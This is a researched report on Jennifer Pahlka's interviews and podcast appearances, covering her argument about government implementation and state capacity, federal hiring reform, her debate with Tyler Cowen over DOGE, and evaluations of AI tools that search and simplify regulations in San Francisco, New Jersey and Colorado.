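# Jennifer Pahlka's interviews and podcast appearances on government capacity and AI

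## Who Jennifer Pahlka is and where she has spoken

Jennifer Pahlka is an American advocate of government reform. She founded Code for America, a nonprofit that helps public agencies deliver services with better technology, and helped start the United States Digital Service (USDS), a federal technology unit created in 2014. Her book *Recoding America* came out on 13 June 2023. Since then she has presented its argument to journalists, economists, senators and specialists in public administration, and increasingly applied it to artificial intelligence.

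### Career

Pahlka did not train as a technologist. She took American Studies at Yale, and her first job was filing paperwork at a child welfare agency, according to CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. She left because the work was too hard for her emotionally, she said in McKinsey's *Delivering services to the public—digitally—with Jennifer Pahlka*. In 1995 she returned with no money from travelling round the world and took a job in San Francisco with a company that ran conferences for software developers. She soon moved to its conference for video game developers. When Kabaservice (2023) asked her in *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka* where her technical expertise came from, she said she was faking it. She does not program or design, but she learned among the game developers how to translate between specialists and everyone else.

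Pahlka next worked on the Web 2.0 conferences, named for the participatory web of the late 2000s, when companies such as Facebook and Flickr were building light products that they could change quickly as they watched people use them. She put those companies on stage, then went to Washington to ask how government built its software, and the contrast horrified her. A friend who was chief of staff to the mayor of Tucson asked why such developers couldn't make apps for his city. He had been through Teach for America, which sends graduates to work in schools, so the new organisation was named Code for America. Pahlka says it began in 2010, while Kabaservice gives the year as 2009. About 525 people applied for the first 20 places, which involved working for a city government for a year on a small stipend.

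One of Code for America's first projects was in Boston, which had changed its rules so that more children could walk to school. The city explained the change in a 14-page brochure in seven-point type, but parents needed to know which schools were in their own walking zone. The team built a website that showed them those schools when they entered an address and their child's age, and had a trial version ready in a couple of weeks. City staff told Pahlka that the normal purchasing process would have taken at least two years and $2 million. Later the organisation rebuilt California's online application for food assistance, cutting the time to apply from 45 minutes on a computer to under ten on a phone, according to Fortune (2025).

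In 2013 Todd Park, President Obama's chief technology officer, recruited her to the White House as his deputy. She spent a year there trying to set up a central team of technologists and designers modeled on Britain's Government Digital Service, and that team became USDS. Tyler Cowen called her its founder when he introduced her in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025). She told Hendrix (2023) in *Recoding America*, an interview that shares its title with her book, that she helped start it.

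A larger, recurring error about that year is that Pahlka helped rescue HealthCare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance, which failed on its first day in 2013. She was not on the rescue team. The New York Times wrote that she "was part of the effort to rescue HealthCare.gov" in its description of Ezra Klein's interview with her, *The Book I Wish Every Policymaker Would Read* (2023), and Kabaservice introduced her as having played a significant role in it. When Jordan Schneider made the same assumption in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, she told him that she had been setting up USDS at the time and that "we retroactively claimed credit for it". She gave a consistent account in Mathematica's *Jennifer Pahlka on Government in the Digital Age* (2023), where she said that while Park was away on the rescue, she was mostly dealing with the Office of Management and Budget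 (OMB), the White House office that oversees spending and agency management. She told Schneider that USDS had been moving very slowly and that she doubts it would have happened without the crisis.

In 2020, after Pahlka had left Code for America to write her book, California governor Gavin Newsom asked her to co-chair a task force on unpaid unemployment claims. She offered Schneider this experience as a better example of her operational work. In WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2023), she said that the day before she started, the head of the state's unemployment agency testified that about 239,000 claims were still waiting for a first look. Her team expected to check that figure in a couple of days, but the count took seven weeks and came to 1.2 or 1.3 million.

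For four years, under Presidents Obama and Trump, she also sat on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The biographer Walter Isaacson served with her. When he interviewed her for PBS's *Want to Fix the Government?* (2023), she said the military's long procurements and many requirements were much the same as those she knew from states and cities.

She is now a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and at the Federation of American Scientists. She also founded the Recoding America Fund. People who heard her talk about the book kept telling her that its ideas had no constituency, and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy suggested that she raise money to build one. She told Schneider that the six-year fund had just under $40 million and was still raising the rest of a planned $120 million.

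### The book's argument and its terms

*Recoding America* is largely about status. Pahlka argues that elected leaders and their policy staff treat making law as the important work and see delivery as "a sort of detail that less important people should deal with", as she told WBUR. A new law then has to be carried out through decades of accumulated rules and software that nobody designed as a whole, and the usual remedies of more money, oversight and rules often add to the burden. She wants people who understand delivery to be involved while policy is being written, and civil servants to have the freedom to serve a law's intent.

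State capacity, the term now used to make this argument, means a government's ability to achieve its own policy goals. Pahlka told Kabaservice that she thinks the phrase never appears in the book, although the whole book argues for it. She distinguishes it from the size of government, since thousands of new staff add little to a process that makes no sense in the first place. Before the pandemic, she wrote of a car whose steering wheel is only loosely connected to the wheels, so that it does not go where the driver intends, no matter who wins the fight to drive.

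Implementation is everything between passing a law and its effect on people: rules, staff, contracts, software and forms. In the Boston case, the walking zones were the policy, and the brochure and the website were two ways of implementing it, only one of which parents could use.

Proceduralism means judging officials by whether they followed the process instead of by the results. Pahlka complained to Hendrix about the common liberal belief that "following the procedure is what gives government legitimacy, not actually the outcome". She told Isaacson that civil servants have to answer for both procedure and outcome, but that their careers very often depend on procedure.

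### The appearances

The 2023 interviews were about Pahlka's book, and most of the hosts admired it. Klein called it one of the best policy books he had read, and Kabaservice was inclined to agree with reviewers who would make politicians read it. Eric Egan, who had worked on government software himself, mostly asked for practical advice in ITIF's *How the US Government Can Do Better in the Digital Age* (2023). Meghna Chakrabarti of WBUR tested Pahlka's views more. She brought in two former federal officials and a Los Angeles film worker who had helped strangers with their unemployment claims, and she raised the argument that a long benefits form may serve the taxpayers who fund the benefit.

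Pahlka repeats stories across her interviews. In the Kabaservice, Hendrix, WBUR, ITIF, PBS and McKinsey interviews, she describes a California claims processor who still called himself the new guy after 17 years. All six accounts come from one remark the man made to a colleague of hers.

In 2024 Pahlka testified in the Senate on rules for government's own use of AI. She also spoke twice that year to Statecraft, an interview series about how government works in practice, once on a panel and once with Andrew Greenway, formerly of Britain's Government Digital Service. She talked with Lloyd Levine, a former California legislator, for UC Riverside School of Public Policy's *Is Gov. Keeping Up?* (2024). She returned to Klein's programme that year with her Niskanen colleague Steven Teles, and the Niskanen Center's *Pahlka and Teles on The Ezra Klein Show Podcast* summarises their appearance.

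Cowen recorded his interview with Pahlka in March 2025, weeks after the Trump administration began its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). One question was whether government could have the disruption it needed without DOGE's chaos. That May, Pahlka and Wole Moses of Microsoft were the guests on the National Academy of Public Administration's *The What, How and Why of AI* (2025). Her 2026 appearances include the CSIS and ChinaTalk podcasts, a panel at Harvard and an episode of Invisible Machines, a podcast about AI. The transcript of the Invisible Machines episode, *Friction Is the Feature*, opens with the tax service's tens of thousands of fax machines and a law that supposedly prevents their removal, though no one can find it.

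Fourteen of the appearances have firm dates:

| Date | Host and outlet | Audience | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | Ezra Klein, The New York Times | General news | Why implementation goes wrong |
| 7 June 2023 | Geoff Kabaservice, Niskanen Center | Political moderates | State capacity; rigid hierarchy |
| 11 June 2023 | Justin Hendrix, Tech Policy Press | Technology and democracy | The gap between laws and results |
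| 14 June 2023 | Meghna Chakrabarti, WBUR | Public radio | Government culture; California's backlog |
| 16 June 2023 | Eric Egan, ITIF | Government IT specialists | User research, procurement |
| 14 July 2023 | Walter Isaacson, PBS | Public television | Excess requirements |
| 26 October 2023 | Mike Burns, Mathematica | Policy researchers | Evidence and delivery |
| 11 June 2024 | Michael Chui, McKinsey | Business | Digital services, with a long passage on AI |
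| 25 October 2024 | Lloyd Levine, UC Riverside School of Public Policy | Public policy school | Government's lag in technology |
| 22 November 2024 | Ezra Klein, with Steven Teles | General news | Institutions; process over outcomes |
| 9 April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler | Economics and ideas | Reforming the bureaucracy |
| 16 May 2025 | National Academy of Public Administration, with Wole Moses | Public administrators | AI in government decisions |
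| 5 February 2026 | Gregory Allen, CSIS | AI policy | Reforming government for AI |
| 27 March 2026 | Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk | Technology policy | State capacity and AI |

Schneider released the audio of the last one under a different title, *Jen Pahlka on an Optimistic Vision for Government Renewal!* (2026).

### When AI became a subject

Neither Pahlka nor her hosts brought up AI in her 2023 interviews with Kabaservice, Hendrix, WBUR, ITIF, PBS and Mathematica, although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022. When she praised automation that year, she meant ordinary software, such as a query that finds every criminal record eligible for clearing and changes a field in a database.

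Pahlka explained why in the McKinsey interview, saying that while writing the book she "didn't really understand what we would use AI for". By the time she spoke to Chui, she had uses in mind. When he asked whether fixing a tangle of old rules meant starting from scratch, she brought up AI unprompted and suggested that it could help find what to simplify. She then described a visit to New Jersey's labour department, where a designer was rewriting the state's confusing letters to unemployed people and ChatGPT looked like a way to do it faster. She had talked about a visit to the same department and the trouble that unclear letters cause in the Mathematica interview, but had not mentioned ChatGPT.

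McKinsey published the episode in June 2024, but the conversation may well be older. Pahlka said that Code for America was 13 years old and that she had left it three years earlier, which fits 2023 better. She was writing about AI soon after the book tour. Before her Senate testimony, she told Schneider, she and Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor, sent OMB a letter about AI rules while it was drafting guidance under President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

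Even then, AI was not the main subject. Niskanen's summary of the November 2024 conversation with Klein and Teles covers polarisation, the pandemic, process and the incoming Trump administration, but does not mention AI. The conversation with Cowen included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, as one topic among several. The National Academy's podcast of May 2025 is the first of the dated interviews to be entirely about AI, and by 2026 the word was in the titles. *Jennifer Pahlka*, an undated interview with WRVO, a public radio station in central New York, previewed her talk "Governing in the Age of AI: Lessons from Recoding America".

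Pahlka still spends much of the time on the older argument. According to the programme's timings, the 70-minute CSIS podcast turns to the need for policy reform at minute 11 and to what AI might do at minute 28. When Schneider asked what the Recoding America Fund was for, Pahlka listed hiring and keeping the right people, clearing away procedure so that they can do the right work, giving them suitable systems (including AI), and letting them test and adjust as they go.

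## Why laws fail in delivery, and what she would change

Pahlka's book recommendations to Ezra Klein's listeners on 6 June 2023 included *Implementation*, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's classic study of a federal jobs programme that went wrong in Oakland, according to The New York Times's description of the episode. She also made a less likely choice, the civil service chapter of *Mandate for Leadership*, the Heritage Foundation's plan for the next Republican president. Pahlka told Kabaservice that its authors saw the same dysfunction as she did and were just as frustrated by it. However, they wanted to make it easier to fire civil servants, while she wanted to make it easier to hire them.

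Pahlka's explanation begins with how work moves through government. Congress passes a law, an agency turns it into regulations, officials turn those into requirements, and staff or contractors build what the requirements describe. Software developers call this kind of sequence a waterfall because work passes only downward, from one stage to the next. People at the bottom who find that a rule has perverse effects have no regular way to tell whoever wrote it.

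When results are bad, legislators add to an agency's requirements, and hardly anyone removes any. Pahlka told Kabaservice that government has no appetite for retiring its technical debt (old code that programmers must clean up from time to time) or its "policy debt". He quoted her book's count of 4,680 changes to the tax code between 2001 and 2012, more than one a day.

Extra staff made things worse during California's unemployment crisis of 2020. The state brought in about 5,000 people, but the backlogged claims needed someone with 17 or more years of experience. The newcomers couldn't process them, and they took up the time of the few people who could. In Statecraft's *What Can the Brits Teach Us About State Capacity?* (2024), Pahlka added that state law reserved the work for permanent civil servants anyway. She also described how the agency's fraud checks backfired. They flagged any claim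 whose details didn't exactly match government records, so people who left out a middle initial waited months, while criminals' bots got through because they filled in stolen data perfectly.

Officials follow such procedures because it is safe to do so. A manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs told Pahlka that he had trained his team to have no opinion on requirements. If his superiors asked for a concrete boat, the team would build one, and he wouldn't be to blame when it sank. She told Kabaservice that hearing this felt like a punch in the gut, but that the manager had a point about how government would judge him.

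### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka uses the term "cascade of rigidity" to describe how a flexible law becomes rigid as it moves down the hierarchy. She gave Kabaservice the example of the control software for a new generation of GPS satellites. Data was taking too long to reach the ground because it had to pass through unnecessary software called an enterprise service bus. A standard internet protocol would have worked, but the contractor, Raytheon, said that the Air Force required the bus.

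Matthew Weaver of USDS traced the requirement from the Air Force's request for proposals up through the technical plans for the Air Force, the Pentagon and the whole federal government. Each document drew on the one above it. Congress had asked for the federal plan so that agencies' systems could work together. That plan included the bus as a suggestion, but officials at each level below assumed that someone above wanted it. Engineers on less closely watched projects told Pahlka that they pretended to have one.

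Computer security rules have become rigid in the same way. Pahlka says the Federal Information Security Management Act leads to a list of about 300 possible safeguards, from which a good security chief might choose 25. The superiors who must approve that choice can't tell whether it is right, but they know who will be blamed if another safeguard turns out to have been necessary. So they ask for all 300, and the time this takes comes mostly out of testing, which would have protected the system better.

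Her fullest example is federal hiring, which she described in The AI Policy Podcast's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026). It concerns the competitive service, the part of the civil service in which agencies assess applicants' relative qualifications. Congress created it in 1883, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Madison and Menchaca (2025), in *Beyond the checkbox*, a paper from Pahlka's own think tank, fill in the résumé screening. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

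1. The statute and the merit principles behind it ask agencies to examine applicants and find the best. Pahlka considers them perfectly reasonable.
2. Applicants rate their own skills on a questionnaire. Anyone who knows the game claims to be an expert in everything.
3. A human resources specialist compares résumés with the job posting, usually without guidance from the manager who has the vacancy. Applicants who copied its keywords do well, and strong candidates who didn't may drop out here.
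4. The office applies veterans' preference, a legal advantage for former members of the armed forces, to those who gave themselves top marks. In a large pool, this largely decides who is on the final list.
5. The manager sees nobody suitable on the list, rejects it and tries some other way to hire.

Pahlka told the podcast's host, Gregory Allen, that human resources offices will say their usual hiring method is the only lawful one. She believes it is inconsistent with the law, because veterans should get their advantage only after passing a real examination, though she couldn't cite the provision from memory. In a pilot that USDS and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) began in 2018, specialists in the relevant field reviewed résumés and interviewed applicants by phone before veterans' preference was applied. OPM endorsed this approach, so agencies did have a lawful alternative. That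 supports at least part of her case, but it doesn't prove that the usual method was unlawful.

### Checking the hiring figures

Pahlka told Allen that 90% of ordinary competitive hires rest entirely on self-assessment, and official data support her claim. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025) covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In the report's main category of open competitive hiring, agencies relied on self-rating questionnaires alone for 91% of announcements, and those announcements produced 92.5% of selections.

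She also said that managers throw out the list in half of all hiring actions. Older data roughly support that figure for lists that led to no hire. *Improving Federal Hiring through the Use of Effective Assessment Strategies* cites an OPM finding that more than half of competitive lists ended without a hire. The Partnership for Public Service (2021), a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce, found that managers made no offer for roughly half of the open competitive announcements in fiscal 2020.

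Her explanation for those failures is harder to confirm. Like Pahlka, Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership said in Federal News Network's *More federal hiring reforms to come* that people rate themselves as experts, so managers receive lists of applicants without the skills to do the job. But if self-rating were the whole problem, adding a test should help. Nextgov's *Can better data improve federal hiring?* (2021) reported that 53% of self-assessed postings led to an offer. Nextgov's *Dashboard Offers Data on Agency Hiring Processes and Lack of Objective Assessments* (2021) reported that, in the same data, the share of postings that led to an offer did not rise or fall with the number and type of assessments. The pilot with specialists did better, cutting the time managers took to choose by more than half. A generic multiple-choice exam may be too weak a remedy.

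Agencies also use questionnaires because they cost less. Madison and Menchaca write that a new test can take many months to develop and cost more than $500,000, while a questionnaire is almost free and can handle the more than 22 million applications that arrive each year. Some of the expense comes from a cascade, since agencies usually pay industrial psychologists to develop tests because they fear lawsuits, although OPM has issued no guidance requiring them to. But Madison and Menchaca also blame decades of pressure on management budgets, which better readings of the law would not relieve.

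Congress addressed self-rating in the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*, which became law that December. For the first three years, agencies must prefer technical assessments, which test the skills a particular job needs, wherever practicable. From 23 December 2027 they must use them, unless the head of an agency certifies that this is not practicable for a type of job. The Trump administration set an earlier deadline of 30 September 2025 for agencies to stop ranking applicants by their self-ratings. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) repeated the ban in February, with exceptions for some junior and seasonal jobs, but still let agencies use questionnaires to check minimum qualifications.

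The 91% figure is for the year before that deadline, so it can't show whether the ban worked. Another part of the reform appears to be late. OPM had planned to update its standards for more than 300 job types by the end of September 2026, but Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) didn't report the start of the first cycle until 30 November.

### When money makes a service worse

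Pahlka claims that a government can have too much money for a project. She said on Conversations with Tyler that when Code for America began working on food stamps in California, around 2012, only Wyoming had a lower share of eligible people enrolled. Maine was near the top, although it had spent orders of magnitude less on its enrolment systems. California could afford to include every requirement anyone proposed and to pay expensive vendors to build the result, an online form with 212 questions. Many applicants tried to fill it out at public libraries, where the computers timed out after 30 minutes, before they could finish.

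Two states are weak evidence for a general rule, and Pahlka was giving the comparison from memory. The form is better evidence, since it is easy to see how the extra questions kept people out. Hiring is a counterexample, because a lack of money helped push agencies towards a worse method. With both the form and hiring, nobody had the job of asking whether the whole process worked for the people using it.

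Governments that can't judge technical work also struggle to judge its price. According to Mert Geyiktepe's account of a Harvard panel on state capacity, Pahlka described a government leader who built a simple website in about an hour, before a vendor proposed charging $8 million for the same functions.

### The four-part programme

Her remedy has four parts: people, procedure, systems, and testing and learning. She described them to Allen and again on ChinaTalk, and they are the basis of the Recoding America Fund.

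Pahlka puts staffing first among the changes she wants. In the Allen interview, she described an engineer who was helping the Internal Revenue Service move its central taxpayer file out of a programming language very few people still know. He was on a fixed term and kept warning the personnel office that it was about to expire. The office did nothing, and he had to leave just as the work was about to start. The agency's leaders had him reinstated a year and a half later, but by then he had another job. Pahlka wants faster hiring on merit and easier removal of poor performers. However, she told Statecraft that she does not consider Schedule F, a plan to strip job protections from many officials, to be civil service reform. She wants civil servants to be able to tell an administration what the scientific evidence shows without losing their jobs.

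For Pahlka, the right work means less procedure. One of her targets is the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which requires the White House to review the forms and surveys that agencies give the public. She told Kabaservice that the Act does not cover most user research, but that nervous officials submit it for review anyway, and that the review can take nine months. When a friend of hers asked for clearance to seek comments from the public, the reviewers decided to invite public comment on the request.

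Pahlka wants agencies to stop treating software as a purchase that is finished on delivery. A permanent team should own a service and keep improving it, with steady funding instead of one large appropriation. She calls this moving from a project model to a product model.

Her best evidence for testing and learning is Universal Credit, which merged several British benefits into one. Andrew Greenway told Statecraft that the first attempt used the waterfall method. After three years it had cost about half a billion dollars, and no user had tried it. The government then started again with a team of about 30, who built a working version of the whole service, tried it on a few people in one area and expanded it gradually. Pahlka described a meeting at which the team showed the minister that one rule would make some claimants' benefits drop suddenly as their income rose, and he immediately agreed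 to change it. During the pandemic, the system handled 12 times the usual demand.

Pahlka would have US legislators write goals into law and give agencies far more freedom over how to meet them. She admitted on ChinaTalk that this faces a serious obstacle: legislators often agree on a programme's rules because they can't agree on its purpose. One may support a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms and another to hold down costs. To write the goal into law, they would have to settle this disagreement, which detailed rules let them avoid.

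To promote this programme, the Fund pays for a network of outside organisations that push governments to reform and help them do it. The Fund's board and staff come from both parties. One project is in North Carolina, where the legislature decided that the state's personnel system was unfit and asked the human resources director to design a new one. The Fund has supported fellows who are helping with the design.

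### Cowen's objections

In March 2025 Tyler Cowen questioned whether accountability for outcomes could work. He argued that outcomes are varied, slow and hard to measure, so officials held accountable for them will end up answering for process again, as happens even in large, successful companies. Pahlka thought that profit gives companies some protection against this, but agreed that in government accountability "collapses more into process, absolutely". She cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, and said that the reforms of the 1990s had relied too heavily on fixed goals. She proposed revising a target as soon as it stops helping.

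That only partly answers the objection. Someone has to decide that a target has failed, and officials are harder to hold to a goal they can revise. On Universal Credit, a minister was in the room to make such decisions, but few programmes can count on that much of a minister's time.

Cowen then defended DOGE. He said that in some 40 years of living near Washington he had seen agencies close, but had never seen anyone really reform their procedures. He suggested that perhaps the only way was to break things, accept two terrible years and be glad of it a decade later. Pahlka said she was sad that nobody had tried a more orderly way. Cowen pointed to Al Gore's "reinventing government" campaign of the 1990s, but she replied that it reflected a 20th-century mindset and that later reformers had been too respectful of existing institutions. She wanted "responsible disruptive change", though when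 Cowen asked whether there was such a thing, she said she didn't know.

On defence she was close to Cowen's position. She had once said at an event that the country would be safer with a smaller military budget, and a senior Air Force official beside her replied that the cut needed to be 50%, because 15% or 20% didn't shock the system enough to change it. She also conceded that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had not made the department meaningfully more agile, despite exceptional talent and support from several defence secretaries. But when Cowen asked what else she would cut in half, she didn't name anything.

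Her main objection to DOGE was that it was cutting in the wrong places. She distinguished between "go energy", the people trying to build something, and "stop energy", the people and rules that hold them back. She estimated that the team behind Direct File, the IRS's free tax-filing service, had ten times as much infrastructure around it devoted to stopping things. A reformer who doesn't first tell the two apart may get rid of the builders. Greenway had made a similar distinction between "stop people" and "go people" on Statecraft, adding that government needs both.

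She also argued that people should judge a government less by how badly it can fail than by how quickly it can recover. A new service should fail early and on a small scale, so that its builders can fix the faults before millions depend on it. She feared that under DOGE the government would lose specialists who would be hard to bring back, and that a backlash would make everyone less tolerant of even small failures. According to the Niskanen Center, she and Steven Teles had already discussed on Klein's programme in November 2024 how a second Trump administration would probably distract from needed reforms.

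Cowen answered that the New Deal agencies had also begun in chaos and that 2025 was remarkably orderly by historical standards. Pahlka accepted the second point as fair. In her replies, she explained how to make better cuts, but not how an orderly reformer would overcome the resistance they both described. The Universal Credit example doesn't show how either. Greenway stressed that its reset came only after everyone involved had recognised a crisis, and that this way of working remains the exception in Britain too.

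### Procedure as protection and as policy

Pahlka's programme gives civil servants more discretion, and she told Kabaservice that many people would "absolutely disagree" with letting them interpret laws. She defended the idea by comparing the results. She was asking officials to pursue what lawmakers had intended, not their own values, especially where the politics were not in dispute. With Allen she borrowed a distinction from the Navy. At the back of a submarine, where a mistake could blow it up, the crew must never deviate from procedure, but at the front they are steering through waters they can't see and sometimes have to improvise. It is hard to decide which end of the submarine a benefits office resembles. An official who gets it wrong may deny someone a legal right, and a quick later fix to the system may not help that person.

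Don Moynihan, a public administration scholar who spoke with Pahlka on the Harvard panel, agreed with much of her diagnosis. He said that a government has to understand and own its systems to change them, and warned that growing political pressure on the civil service was putting young people off joining it. But Geyiktepe reports that the two differed in emphasis on where the burdens come from. Pahlka described decades of well-meant safeguards, such as those behind New Jersey's thousands of pages of unemployment rules. Moynihan said burdens are often strategic, a way of making policy by other means, and expected new work requirements for benefits to create more of them.

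If he is right, showing legislators how badly a process works won't always persuade them to fix it, because some of them want it to work badly. Pahlka has moved towards this view. On ChinaTalk she said that Medicaid work requirements, which make some people prove that they work or lose their public health insurance, were deliberately designed to make the system run poorly, and that voters would have to reject them. She also said she no longer believes that exposing a foolish rule is enough to get rid of it, since "there are constituencies for every dumb thing". Schneider guessed that reformers could fix about 80% of the problems before reaching real ideological disagreements. Pahlka said he might be right, but warned that some people benefit even from those problems.

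## What AI can and cannot do for government

Pahlka wants government to use AI mainly to read rules. There are more of them than any official could read, so officials often can't tell which of their procedures they are free to change. In its listing for her February 2026 podcast, CSIS highlights two uses: helping public servants challenge outdated practices and helping policymakers simplify complex regulations.

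### Law or habit

Her example of an antiquated practice is the fax machine. A new chief information officer at the Treasury, working on the Internal Revenue Service, asked staff why the agency had so many. They told him that by law certain kinds of information could only come in by fax, because a regulation called it the most secure method. Nobody could show him the regulation, but he would have to prove that it didn't exist to get rid of the machines.

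Pahlka was certain that no statute requires the faxes. She told Gregory Allen on The AI Policy Podcast that about nine times in ten, what staff take for law is someone's interpretation of it, which officials can change without Congress. Allen imagined a 1985 memo that called fax the most secure method in most cases and that everyone later treated as law. He guessed that an employee would once have needed six weeks to research whether such a rule was really law, and Pahlka thought it would take longer. A language model could search the documents far faster and might also identify the official who could withdraw the memo. She hopes the Recoding America Fund can give such tools to anyone in a bureaucracy, but said that the full set did not exist yet.

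The nine-in-ten figure is her impression, not a count. The evidence on how well AI can search the law is better. Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which Dan Ho directs, built a tool called STARA to find every provision relevant to a question. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains that STARA splits a legal code into provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references each depends on. A language model then classifies the provisions, and the tool organises the results.

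*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law, comparing its answers with a survey that takes federal lawyers more than six months to compile. STARA scored 83%, while commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis scored 58% and 64%. In some of STARA's apparent mistakes, it had found provisions that the lawyers missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. But RegLab made those corrections only for its own tool, so the 92% is not comparable with the commercial scores.

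Showing that a rule doesn't exist is harder than getting most answers right, because the search must not miss anything. Even after the corrections, STARA missed about one in nine of the provisions it should have found. It came close to finding everything in earlier tests on federal statutes, but the fax rule, if there is one, could be in a regulation, a manual or an old memo that nobody has loaded into it. An official who relied on the search would still have to accept some risk of being wrong, and government doesn't reward officials for taking that risk.

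### New Jersey's 7,119 pages

New Jersey's legislators summoned the state's labor commissioner to account for the pandemic backlogs in unemployment payments. He brought boxes labeled as holding 7,119 pages of active unemployment insurance regulations to the hearing and put them on the table.

Pahlka blames the delays on the rules that states' benefit systems have to apply, which states and Congress have been adding to since the Social Security Act of 1935. She disagrees with a common explanation, that the delays were due to COBOL, the decades-old programming language in which many of these systems run. When she and others examined the systems in California and elsewhere, they found that the old code was slow to change but very stable, and could process enormous numbers of claims.

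The commissioner meant that legislators wanted a system that could handle 10 or 20 times as many claims in an emergency and shrink afterwards, at a reasonable cost. Computers can handle that increase when the work is a simple calculation. But when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to question them both, which can take weeks, and a state can't train 20 times as many adjudicators in a month. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), another RegLab study, reports that the national share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic.

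Pahlka doesn't expect a model to turn 7,119 pages into a hundred good ones, but it could find provisions that conflict or no longer serve any purpose, trace where each came from and set out the trade-offs in removing it. A few legislative assistants could never do that by hand. People would still have to decide what the programme is for. She told ChinaTalk that if the aim is to keep people out of deeper poverty until they find work, a state should ask whether its fine distinctions about how a job ended help. Legislators could use data to answer that question, but they would have to judge for themselves whether someone who quit deserves the same payment as someone whose employer closed.

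A shorter draft could also help test whether politicians are willing to simplify the rules. Pahlka said the rules would need more than 20 pages but far fewer than 7,000. Nobody had tested politicians' will to simplify them, she said, because nobody had shown what the result should look like. AI could help write that version, but Pahlka cautioned that "it cannot get that law passed."

She gave Allen a similar example from Maryland, which has 4,500 job classifications. Allen suspected that managers had added them one at a time because they couldn't hire anyone whose job was not on the list. Pahlka agreed and said that managers also added them to pay someone more than the existing classifications allowed. A model could pick out the classifications that describe the same work. But if two of them have different salaries, someone has to decide which salary to keep, and some employees may be paid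 less as a result.

Governments have simplified their work without AI. Pahlka told Jordan Schneider about "work simplification", a practice under President Eisenhower of constantly reviewing and streamlining procedures. Later governments stopped doing this, and the rules they have accumulated since are why AI is so useful now.

### San Francisco repeals its reports

San Francisco has used AI to find obsolete rules and then repealed them. Its municipal code and resolutions run to about 16 million words. City Attorney David Chiu and RegLab chose a narrow target, the written reports that city law requires from departments. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) sets out what they did:

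1. RegLab used STARA to search for every required report. It found 528, compared with roughly 177 in 2000.
2. City lawyers set aside 40 that were in the city charter, came from ballot measures, or had recent or pending changes.
3. They asked departments which of the other 488 were obsolete, duplicated or no longer useful.
4. Chiu proposed an ordinance to delete 140 and modify 34, leaving 64% of the 488 alone.

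One of the reports was a biennial account of zones for newspaper racks, though the city had removed all the racks. Chiu said the city would probably never have attempted the project without the tool. Pahlka moderated a discussion with him and Ho, which the Niskanen Center's *Modernizing municipal code with technology* (2025) advertised as a powerful example of how to modernise government.

Chiu announced the ordinance in June 2025, but the Board of Supervisors did not adopt it until 21 July 2026. A month earlier, the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, told a committee that she and a colleague couldn't always work out what the 362 pages changed, and that the official summary omitted some changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar had to run the text through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand it, according to Mission Local (2026).

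The board postponed its vote for two weeks. Amendments restored several reports, including those on sexual harassment and the domestic violence data that the police and district attorney share. The ordinance then passed seven to four (Mission Local, 2026). One objection was that the city would audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted no because she thought removing reports involved policy decisions and the process had been inadequate.

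Supervisor Shamann Walton complained to the board that everyone but the public had had a chance to weigh in. The attempt to remove procedure also led to a new one. Calvillo said she would start sending overly complex bills back to the city attorney to divide into smaller ones, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The search worked, and the city changed its law as a result. But its figures count reports, not the staff hours saved. The method also relied on departments to say which of their own reports they could do without. That was sensible for reports on newspaper racks, but the officials who find a surveillance audit burdensome may be the ones it is meant to check.

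Ohio has claimed much larger cuts, saying it used a Deloitte tool to remove five million words, a third of the state code. Hariri and Ho, who cite the claim in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), were sceptical that AI could do such work from start to finish. The best of the five models they tested on state unemployment law was right 68% of the time, although all five are now well out of date.

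### A tool for adjudicators

Pahlka also told Allen about RegLab's work with the adjudicators who decide whether people qualify for unemployment insurance. She said eligibility for food stamps depends mostly on income, but unemployment cases take judgement, and the lab was building tools to help staff handle them faster. In RegLab's trial in Colorado, the tool didn't make adjudicators faster.

The tool suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions for the worker or employer, leaving the decision to the adjudicator. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators work on a sample of 200 old claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. The tool saved an average of four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with the tool showed no clear preference for them.

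The same reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires Colorado had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, though in only 90 comparisons. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the original questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators had no backlog, may have been unusually skilled and knew that researchers were watching. The tool might therefore be more useful to hurried or inexperienced staff in a crisis, which is when Pahlka most wants help, but the trial didn't test that. RegLab also had to use a small open model because claimants' data could not leave the state's systems, and a stronger model might do better.

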